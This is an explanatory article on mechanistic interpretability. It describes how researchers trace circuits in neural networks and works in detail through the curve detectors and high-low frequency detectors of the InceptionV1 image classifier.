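# Reverse engineering circuits in neural networks, and how people learn to do it

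## What a circuit is and how one is traced

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, but nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to tell a dog from a car. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps by inspecting the network's internals, much as an engineer might work out what compiled software does from its machine code. A circuit is a small part of a trained network that carries out a computation a person can describe, such as detecting a long curve from several shorter ones.

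The detailed study of circuits began with image models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI started a series of articles in the online journal Distill, aiming to study one network neuron by neuron. They chose InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could hope to cover them all.

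### Neurons, convolutions and transformers

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The output is called the neuron's activation. In InceptionV1 the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2, 1 and 3, weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −1. The total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises from 1 to 4, the total drops to −1 and the activation is 0. The second input inhibits the neuron because its weight is negative, while the other two excite it.

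Networks stack neurons in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Convolution lets an image model use far fewer weights than it would need if every neuron had its own connection to every pixel. A convolutional neuron takes its input from a small window, say 5×5 positions, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, in effect a map of where a pattern occurs. Researchers usually count the whole grid as one neuron, or channel, because a single set of weights produces it. A 5×5 square of weights then connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. A positive weight in the top left corner means that activity in the earlier channel, up and to the left, excites the later one. Because these weights are arranged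 spatially, researchers can draw them as an image.

Language models and many newer image models use a different design, the transformer. A language transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons much like the one in the example and work on each token separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It also points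 out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. This argument doesn't apply to neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them individually.

### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Distill series, supplied most of the vocabulary. There, a feature is a quantity the network computes from its input, and a meaningful feature responds to a property a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in the same layer. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights that connect them in the original network.

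On this basis they made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

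Olah and colleagues called all three claims "speculative" and compared them with the claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but his claim that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong. The claims about networks are also best read as hypotheses, and the evidence for them was uneven from the start. To support the claim that features are understandable, Olah and colleagues cited thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, though a sceptical literature held that image networks respond mostly to texture and local patterns. For circuits, they had a few worked examples and argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For universality, they had found a couple of simple features in several image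 models, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Universality still matters a great deal, because if it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

The terms "feature" and "circuit" are less precise than their definitions suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of "feature" and tentatively chose a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular. The meaning of "circuit" has also shifted, and Nanda calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. In much of the work on language models, it means any set of components that together produce some behaviour, with no description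 of the weights between them and no claim that the set is the smallest that would do so. Listing the components in this way doesn't explain the algorithm they carry out.

### From a neuron to a hypothesis

To trace a circuit, researchers first choose a unit, usually one neuron. They refer to it by layer and number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 in the layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Neurons are a convenient choice, but they may not be the right units. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article on the same network, reported that random combinations of neurons also often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. A plausible interpretation of a unit is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with it.

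Researchers next run a large set of real images through the network and collect the ones that activate the neuron, called its dataset examples. They need to look at more than the strongest few, because a neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly, but far more often, to something unrelated. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, and only then compared his labels with the activations. Hiding the activations keeps the labeller's expectations about the neuron from biasing the labels.

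Even a careful sample shows only correlations. Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone could call it a clock detector when it responds to the curved rim. The choice of dataset can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied a Google language model and found that single neurons could appear to encode one simple concept when they encoded something far more complex, partly because ordinary text collections cover only a small part of the range of possible sentences. Annotators who saw top examples from different collections assigned very different meanings to the same direction. Dataset examples are still indispensable because they show what a unit does on the inputs the network handles in practice.

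Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, the process produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron but is almost impossible for a person to interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing fine-grained noise, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. Stronger constraints produce more natural images but make it harder to tell whether a given detail came from the neuron or from the constraint.

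This adds a causal link, because everything in the finished image results from pushing the activation up. If the process yields curves and never clock hands, that is evidence against the clock theory. But the result is usually one extreme example, and it may show only one of several things that excite the neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The dataset examples included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture.

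A more basic objection came from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that feature visualization can be made to fail completely. They wired together six units, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, to make a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows something else, such as a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody expects to find such a deliberately built circuit in an ordinary network, but their second result came from unmanipulated networks. They compared the units that visualizations activate with the units that natural images of the same class activate, and found that the networks process the two kinds of image largely along different paths. A feature visualization therefore shows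 that a pattern is enough to excite a neuron, but not that the same pattern excites it in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful, but their results give good reason to check its findings against photographs.

### Reading the weights

So far the researcher has looked only at a neuron's inputs and output. The distinctive step in circuits research is to read the weights that connect it to other neurons. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a method. The researcher picks a neuron, lists the neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights to it, and draws each square of weights beside a feature visualization of the neuron it comes from. The visualizations serve as labels, like variable names in a program. If a "car" neuron has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field and from a wheel detector in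 the lower part, the weights roughly describe a car as windows above wheels. The outgoing weights show which later neurons use the result. A supposed curve detector is more credible if it feeds mainly into neurons for circles and spirals than if it feeds into neurons for clocks.

Weights describe how one unit affects another on every input. For a single image, attribution is more useful. Between neighbouring layers, it is the activation multiplied by the weight. In the numerical example above, the three inputs contributed 1, −1 and 3 to the total, so the third contributed the most, although the first also raised the total. For one layer, before the nonlinear function, these contributions add up exactly to the total, apart from the constant bias. Across several layers, attribution becomes an approximation, and sometimes a poor one.

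Researchers can misinterpret a network's weights even though they know the exact values. To interpret a neuron's connections, they need correct labels for the earlier neurons, so early errors carry over. Networks also have many small weights that nobody has time to inspect, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much they miss by leaving these out. Researchers often multiply the weights of successive layers together to skip over a narrow intermediate layer. This can hide a connection if an early neuron excites a later one in some contexts and inhibits it in others, because the two effects cancel in the product. Some weights may also be by-products of the way the network packs its features together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to regard these as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to explanations of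 a whole model. One response is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to read.

### Testing the account

The hypothesis now needs to be stated carefully. "This neuron detects curves" could mean that curves themselves, rather than something correlated with them, cause the neuron to fire. It could also mean that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, or that it has no other function. *Curve Detectors* treats these as separate claims that each need their own evidence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from across the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain that the field has too often presented hypotheses as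 conclusions.

The easiest test is to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. For a curve detector, one can draw artificial curves at every angle and radius, along with straight lines and sharp corners, which should barely activate it. A much more demanding test is to set the weights by hand according to the theory and check whether the hand-built version behaves like the original, as researchers have done for curve detectors.

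A neuron may detect curves reliably but have no effect on what the network does afterwards, so predicting its activations correctly doesn't establish its role. Testing for an effect requires an intervention. Ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. But either value may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the change in output may then reflect that unusual state. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this objection and the usual alternative, which is to replace the activation with the one the same neuron has on another input.

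Activation patching is an alternative to ablation, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a worked example. To find where a language model stores the location of a landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one layer with the saved values. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark it is. The researcher repeats this for every layer. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the experiment holds those features constant, whereas ablation would disturb everything at once.

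The direction of copying affects which components a researcher finds. If the Colosseum prompt is the normal case and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one, copying normal activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the normal run tests whether it is necessary. When a component C is active only if A and B are both active, restoring A alone does not activate C, because B is still corrupted. The same is true of restoring B alone, so a researcher who tests only for sufficiency will miss both. When either A or B is enough to activate C, corrupting only one of them has no effect, because the other still activates C, and the test for necessity misses both. Real language models contain backup components of this second kind, which compensate when the main one fails. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite,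 the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component looked less than a third as important as it was.

Interventions provide the strongest available evidence about cause, but what they reveal depends on the inputs chosen. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will find the components that distinguish the two leaders. It will miss the components that represent that the answer should be a country, because this is the same in both prompts. Results on one set of prompts also do not show how the model behaves on others.

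### Neurons with more than one meaning

The procedure works best when each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that fires for city names, date formats and fragments of code. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

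Superposition is a hypothesis that explains polysemantic neurons by proposing that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but kept all five, arranged like the points of a regular pentagon, when each was rarely present. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour. This interference is tolerable if the two features seldom occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far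 their results carry over to real networks. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from the way training penalizes activity. Researchers still dispute whether superposition accounts for the polysemantic neurons in real models.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool built on the superposition hypothesis. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activation vector x of a layer as

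x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the given input. The list of directions is longer than the list of neurons, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while penalizing the use of many features at once. Gorton trained such autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as inputs, and some polysemantic neurons came apart into cleaner pieces. The reconstruction is never perfect. When researchers put the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features back into GPT-4, Sharkey and colleagues report, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features also vary with the data used to train the autoencoder, which is uncomfortable for a method that many hoped would find the network's own basic units.

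## Curve detectors: an algorithm read from the weights and rebuilt by hand

Curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, and each responds to curved lines facing a particular way. One of them is 3b:379, the neuron that responds to so many photographs of clocks. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes how the ten neurons behave. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then worked out how the weights produce that behaviour and hand-wrote a network that imitates it.

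Almost everyone in the field accepts that image models learn edge detectors in their first layer, but many doubted the reports of detectors for ears or faces. The researchers started with curves partly because they lie somewhere between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can make as many test images as needed, and the neurons are close enough to the input that a person can follow every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the category of a photograph, not directly to detect curves. The researchers expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them.

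### Ten neurons, ten directions

Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that the mixed3b detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. The detectors also tolerate much larger and smaller curves. Their directions cover the full 360 degrees, because a curve turned upside down is a different curve, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn. The ten neurons' preferred angles are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones, while even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. The layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, and *Curve Detectors* suggested that these help to fill the gaps.

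As a curve turns away from a neuron's best angle, the response falls off in a bell shape. At about 45 degrees the neuron's weighted total is near zero. Beyond that the curve inhibits the neuron, and curves facing the wrong way produce the most negative totals. Most parts of most photographs contain no suitable curve, so the neurons usually don't fire. For 3b:379, the total before ReLU averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11% of cases. Strong responses are much rarer, because the frequency of positive activations drops exponentially with their size.

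Changes in colour, texture and brightness have little effect on how strongly the neurons respond. They do respond more when the two sides of a curve have different colours, though the particular colours matter little. They also respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers did not expect this effect, which they call combing.

### The evidence from images

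Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers also optimized the images to differ from one another. A neuron with two unrelated functions would probably have produced two kinds of image. The researchers also needed to know how the curve neurons respond to ordinary photographs, which usually activate them weakly or not at all.

The blind labelling experiment used the same number of images from each 100-unit band of 3b:379's activations. Cammarata sorted the images into four groups: curves at roughly the right angle, imperfect curves (such as those that were too flat or interrupted by a corner), images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Good curves produced the strongest activations and flawed curves produced weaker ones, while curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative totals.

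Many images excited the neuron even though Cammarata had seen no curve in them. To find out why, the researchers calculated the attribution to 3b:379 from the previous layer, mixed3a, and made an image that showed what the contributions had in common. This often revealed a faint curve in the photograph. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages. The researchers concluded that 3b:379 detected curves in these images better than a person. They may be right, but this evidence is weaker than the blind labels because it uses the network's internals to correct the human judgement that was supposed to test them.

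The rarity of strong activations causes another problem. Most images that excite 3b:379 do so weakly, and most images labelled as curves excite it weakly or not at all. Labelling errors among the huge number of weak cases would have dominated the usual measure of how many curves the neuron finds, so the researchers chose not to publish it. Instead of counting every image equally, they weighted each by its activation, reasoning that a strong activation has more effect on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. That is plausible, but much of the remaining 45% could have another cause, so the claim that the neuron has no secondary function depends more on the other experiments.

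In one of these, the researchers took photographs that strongly excited one curve neuron, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. As the first neuron's response faded, the next one's rose, and so on around the circle. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect the same feature at different orientations, though it doesn't show what that feature is.

The researchers drew artificial curves so they could vary one property at a time. They used many radii and orientations and plotted the response to each curve as a heat map. Some of these drawings excited a neuron far more than photographs normally do, up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The region of strong response on the heat map is roughly triangular, because tight curves excite a neuron over a wider range of angles than gentle ones. They do so because a tight curve runs through many directions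 within a small space, with a full circle containing all of them, while a nearly straight line contains hardly any.

Straight edges also excite the neurons a little, within a narrow range of angles. To test whether 3b:379 responds to any shape with an edge in the right direction, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines and rotated them. The neuron responded weakly when either line ran along the path of its curve, and most strongly when both did, which is where the corner looks most like a curve. When they rounded the corner in stages, the response grew at each stage. The neuron therefore seems to respond to edges and corners because they resemble part of a curve. The researchers couldn't test every possible shape, but corners were a sensible place to look for a counterexample.

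The heat maps also showed that some barely visible changes in a curve shifted the response by several standard deviations. The researchers saw the same fragility in other groups of neurons, as early as the second layer. So "curve detector" describes how these neurons usually behave, but a carefully chosen image can probably make them respond differently.

### From edges to curves in five layers

These experiments show what the neurons respond to but not how the network computes it. For that, the researchers had to follow the weights through the first five layers:

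1. **conv2d0** contains mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter responds to a short edge or stripe at a particular angle. These filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so that one responds where light changes to dark and the other where dark changes to light.
2. **conv2d1** combines the two members of such pairs. The resulting neurons respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. This is one source of the curve detectors' indifference to brightness.
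3. **conv2d2** joins edges within a 3×3 window. About a quarter of its neurons respond to lines, and a few respond to very small curves.
4. **mixed3a** contains better line detectors and the first curve detectors that resemble those of the next layer.
5. **mixed3b** combines these lines and early curves into the ten curve detectors.

From conv2d2 onwards, much the same rule connects each set of shape detectors to the next. An earlier detector excites a later one at the positions where its line or small curve would be tangent to the larger shape. The top of an arch, for example, is horizontal, so horizontal line detectors have positive weights at the top centre of the window. The left side slopes upwards, so detectors for rising lines have positive weights there, and detectors for falling lines have positive weights on the right.

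The weights between early and late curve detectors follow the same rule. For two neurons with the same orientation, Olah and colleagues show a 5×5 square in which the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. If the early detector is turned slightly to one side, its positive weights are often larger on the part of the curve it fits better. Early detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights along the whole curve.

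These negative weights probably explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the echo found in mixed3a. A curve detector in mixed3a responds strongly to its own curve and weakly to the mirror image, 180 degrees away. *Curve Detectors* calls the weak response an echo. Suppose a curve facing the wrong way produces an echo of 2 in one early detector and an activation of 10 in the early detector that matches it. If their weights to the later neuron are 1 and −0.5, the total is 2 − 5 = −3, and ReLU turns it into zero.

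Combing is harder to explain. Curves in photographs often have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, and responding to these lines may be useful. Combing might also help detect fur. Or it could be a by-product of the wiring that keeps the neurons from responding to a repeating texture of parallel lines, in which case the response to crossing lines would have no use of its own. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations. Other image models also show combing, and one experiment found a hint of it in the visual cortex of a macaque.

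### Reading weights across several layers

The 5×5 squares of weights described above do not exist anywhere in InceptionV1 as stored numbers. They come from multiplying weights together to skip a bottleneck, which compresses the channels of mixed3a into a few before the 5×5 convolution to save computation. The channels in the bottleneck are often polysemantic, so labelling them individually is rarely worthwhile. If neuron a connects to bottleneck channel k with weight u, and k connects to neuron b at position (x, y) with weight v, the combined weight is

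W(a→b, x, y) = Σₖ u(a→k) · v(k→b, x, y)

where the sum runs over all the bottleneck channels. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. In practice, researchers replace every nonlinear step between the two neurons with the closest linear one and calculate how a small change in a would then alter b. The same method works across any number of layers.

Skipping layers can make the structure clearer. The strongest inputs to the neuron 3b:208 come from five neurons that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, and their combined effect is hard to describe. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour at the centre.

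Such a product can hide a connection because it ignores ReLU. Suppose *a* excites two bottleneck channels with weights of 2 and 1, and these connect to *b* with weights of 0.5 and −1. The expanded weight is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so *a* appears to have no effect on *b*. But if other inputs push the second channel below zero, ReLU sets it to zero, and *a* excites *b* with a strength of 1. To check for this, a researcher can calculate the effect of *a* on *b* for particular images, or search for the largest effect *a* could have. Expanded weights across many layers also tend to form smooth patterns that look like electron orbitals, which *Visualizing Weights* does not explain.

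### How symmetry shortens the explanation

The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, far too many to describe individually. A short description is possible only because the same pattern occurs again and again at different angles. Mathematicians call a function f equivariant if it satisfies

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is a patch of image, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations, and g is a rotation. The equation means that rotating the patch has the same effect as moving the activations along the list: the neuron that responded before falls silent and its neighbour takes over. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the curve detectors satisfy it approximately.

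The weights have the same symmetry. If turning two neurons by the same angle leaves their relationship unchanged, the weights between them should also stay the same, except that their 5×5 square rotates. Suppose ten early curve detectors connect to ten later ones, making 100 pairs with 25 weights each, or 2,500 weights. With perfect symmetry, only the difference in angle between the two neurons matters, so ten squares, or 250 numbers, describe all the connections. Several layers of the curve circuit have families like this, and symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the whole circuit by a factor of about 50.

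Convolution is a simpler case of the same idea, with shifts in place of rotations. Its symmetry is built in by design, whereas InceptionV1 learned its rotational symmetry in training, so that symmetry is imperfect. Some families have members missing, and a neuron may have a connection that the others in its family lack, which an explanation based on the family will overlook. The examples used as illustrations are also clearer than average. Olah and colleagues illustrate the connections from early to late curves with four detectors at right angles to one another, which they say they chose for their clean weights and even spacing.

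They also tested whether the families they had found were real or just a convenient way for people to sort neurons. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. If curve detectors are a rotating family, such a network should learn them as one of its sets. The network learned curve detectors this way, along with several other families they had identified in mixed3b, such as detectors for object boundaries and for the way fur parts. They did not tune the network and its accuracy was very poor, so the experiment doesn't test whether built-in symmetry makes a better classifier.

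### Writing the network by hand

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk about convolutional neural networks, Olah asked how the team could know it wasn't fooling itself with a plausible but wrong explanation of the weights. One answer was to build curve detectors from scratch, using the team's explanation of how they work. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, from the first edge filters to the finished curve detectors, and Cammarata later extended the work. No training took place, and Olah set the weights without looking at those of InceptionV1.

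The researchers then showed both networks the same artificial curves, over a range of radii and orientations, and compared the responses. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons "approximate the natural ones" across that range. Unlike the hand-written neurons, InceptionV1's detectors respond in much the same way when colour and texture change.

Reconstruction is a harder test than description because a program needs exact numbers. Someone can write that lines excite curves along the tangent without deciding how strongly, how far from the tangent, or what should happen to a line that is 20 degrees off. If the description had left out an essential step, the rebuilt neurons would most likely have responded to the wrong shapes, or to everything. Philosophers of science call this stage of research "recomposing" a mechanism. Scientists first break the mechanism down into parts and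 work out what each part does, and they may then put the parts together into a working model. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this philosophical work, which was developed for biological mechanisms, to explainable AI (XAI) and uses the curve study as a main example. Rabiza describes recomposing as optional, and few people have done it in research on neural networks.

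The hand-written network shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because two programs can give the same outputs and work differently inside. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the real weights, where the researchers first found the algorithm. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together than either would be alone. The match may also be only partly a prediction. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might contribute to the safety of AI systems, describes the rebuilt circuit as "hand-tuned". If the researchers kept tuning the circuit until its responses looked right, part of the agreement comes from fitting it to the test.

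The same review says that the rebuilt circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained one. This overstates the result, because indifference to colour and texture was one of the main findings and the rebuilt circuit did not reproduce it. The failure shows where the account is incomplete. InceptionV1's shape detectors take in more information about colour and texture from one layer to the next, and Cammarata traced some of these connections. The hand-written version captures the part of the algorithm that handles geometry, but lacks what makes the real neurons reliable on photographs, with their fur, shadows and patterned backgrounds. Some of what is missing may be in the many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

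A match on drawn curves also doesn't show whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use the hand-written neurons. Later neurons combine curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One could test the hand-written neurons in this role by swapping them in for the originals and measuring how much classification accuracy falls. It would probably fall noticeably, because the hand-written neurons handle colour and texture poorly.

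### Curves that no single neuron detects

The work so far assumed that the neuron is the right unit. The gaps in the circle of orientations suggested that this might not be quite true. In 2024, Gorton re-examined these gaps with sparse autoencoders, whose features are directions across many neurons. The autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the layer's 5×5 convolution branch, which contains most of the curve detectors.

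Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron in the family responds. Gorton showed this using the same artificial curves as *Curve Detectors*, plotting neurons and features side by side. The plots include only some of the new features, and Gorton doesn't list their angles or claim to have found every missing one. But the plots show that InceptionV1 represents curve orientations that a search through individual neurons would miss.

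The double curve neurons were an obvious place to look for the missing orientations. Gorton found that the autoencoder split one of them, 3b:359, mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the neuron's angles, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on feature activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses. A heavier penalty discourages the autoencoder from describing one curve with several features, so it would tend to remove an overlapping feature whether or not the network used it.

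Gorton's original experiment assumed that each feature would stay within a single branch of the layer. In a follow-up, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches together and found that many features were spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on neurons in the 5×5 branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch will therefore miss part of some features.

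The account of the ten neurons still holds. They respond to curves, and the route from edges to curves is still there in the weights. But they represent less of the network's curve detection than they first appeared to. A circle detector in the next layer may also receive information about the missing orientations, through small weights from neurons that nobody had labelled as curve detectors. A diagram of connections between single neurons would leave this out. Gorton did not trace how earlier layers produce the new features, so whether these features follow the same tangent rule remains to be tested.

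*Zoom In* also showed curve detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet). *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later found them in the second layer of a vision transformer, a very different kind of image model that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Each detector responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the whole circle. The paper also describes a circuit that builds curves from lines, much as InceptionV1 does. Like Gorton's additions, these detectors are autoencoder features. In blind ratings, people found such features easier to interpret than individual neurons at every layer of the transformer.

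## High-low frequency detectors: explaining a feature nobody expected

Researchers had good reason to look for curve detectors. Neuroscientists had already found neurons that respond to curves in animal brains, and it is easy to guess how a network might build a curve from edges. But if circuits research works only on features that people would have thought of anyway, it will miss much of what a network does. High-low frequency detectors are a useful test because the OpenAI group had not thought of them before finding them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the ten curve detectors.

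Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is high in gravel and small print, and low in a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall. A high-low frequency detector responds when fine texture on one side of its window meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. In a photograph of a bird in front of a blurred hedge, these neurons would tend to fire along the bird's outline, where sharp feathers meet the blur.

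### Sorting a thousand neurons

The group found the detectors during a survey of InceptionV1. Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron, and they began with the 1,056 in the first five layers. They looked at each neuron's feature visualizations, dataset examples and strongest connections, then grouped neurons that seemed to detect similar things.

| Layer | Neurons | Main groups, with approximate shares where available |
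|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors (85% together) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts; colour contrast; coarse, low-frequency edges |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (25%); tiny curves; corners; fine and coarse textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (6%); early curves; small circles; triangles; black-and-white detectors |
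| mixed3b | 480 | Curve detectors (2%); object boundaries; circles and spirals; fur; crude heads |

The figure for the first layer comes from Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter summary of the survey. Two kinds of neuron make up most of that layer, whereas mixed3b has more than a dozen groups, so each group's share is smaller. Some neurons have very simple circuits, such as the black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Nearly all of its large weights are negative, and these come from colour detectors, so it fires when there is no colour to inhibit it.

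The groups depend on human judgement. The researchers studied a few neurons for months and many for only a few minutes. They suspected that some groups were real divisions within the network and others were just convenient labels. Automatic labelling would not have solved this. One neuron in mixed3b correlates best with cats, but a closer look suggests that it detects whiskers pointing left.

### What the fifteen neurons respond to

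Schubert and colleagues generated a varied set of feature visualizations for the same neuron, and every image had fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The photographs that activated 3a:136 most strongly showed a similar contrast, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background. But the neuron also fired at the text of a watermark, and where an MP3 player's brushed metal met its shiny screen, so it does not simply detect object outlines.

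This evidence is weaker than the evidence for curve detectors, because the researchers looked at the photographs that activated the neuron most and did no blind labelling across the full range of activations.

The researchers also made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. They are therefore an equivariant family, like the curve detectors.

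### Making the weights readable

A detector's preferred direction could come from the previous layer, conv2d2. If conv2d2 already had neurons that respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in a particular direction, mixed3a would only need to refine them, much as late curve detectors refine early ones. Alternatively, conv2d2 might detect fine and smooth textures regardless of direction, and the direction would then have to come from where each texture excites or inhibits the detector.

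The weights mostly support this alternative. Most of the inputs to 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. One of these groups responds to fine textures and the other to coarse or smooth ones. The same two groups feed the other high-low frequency detectors, with the pattern of weights rotated.
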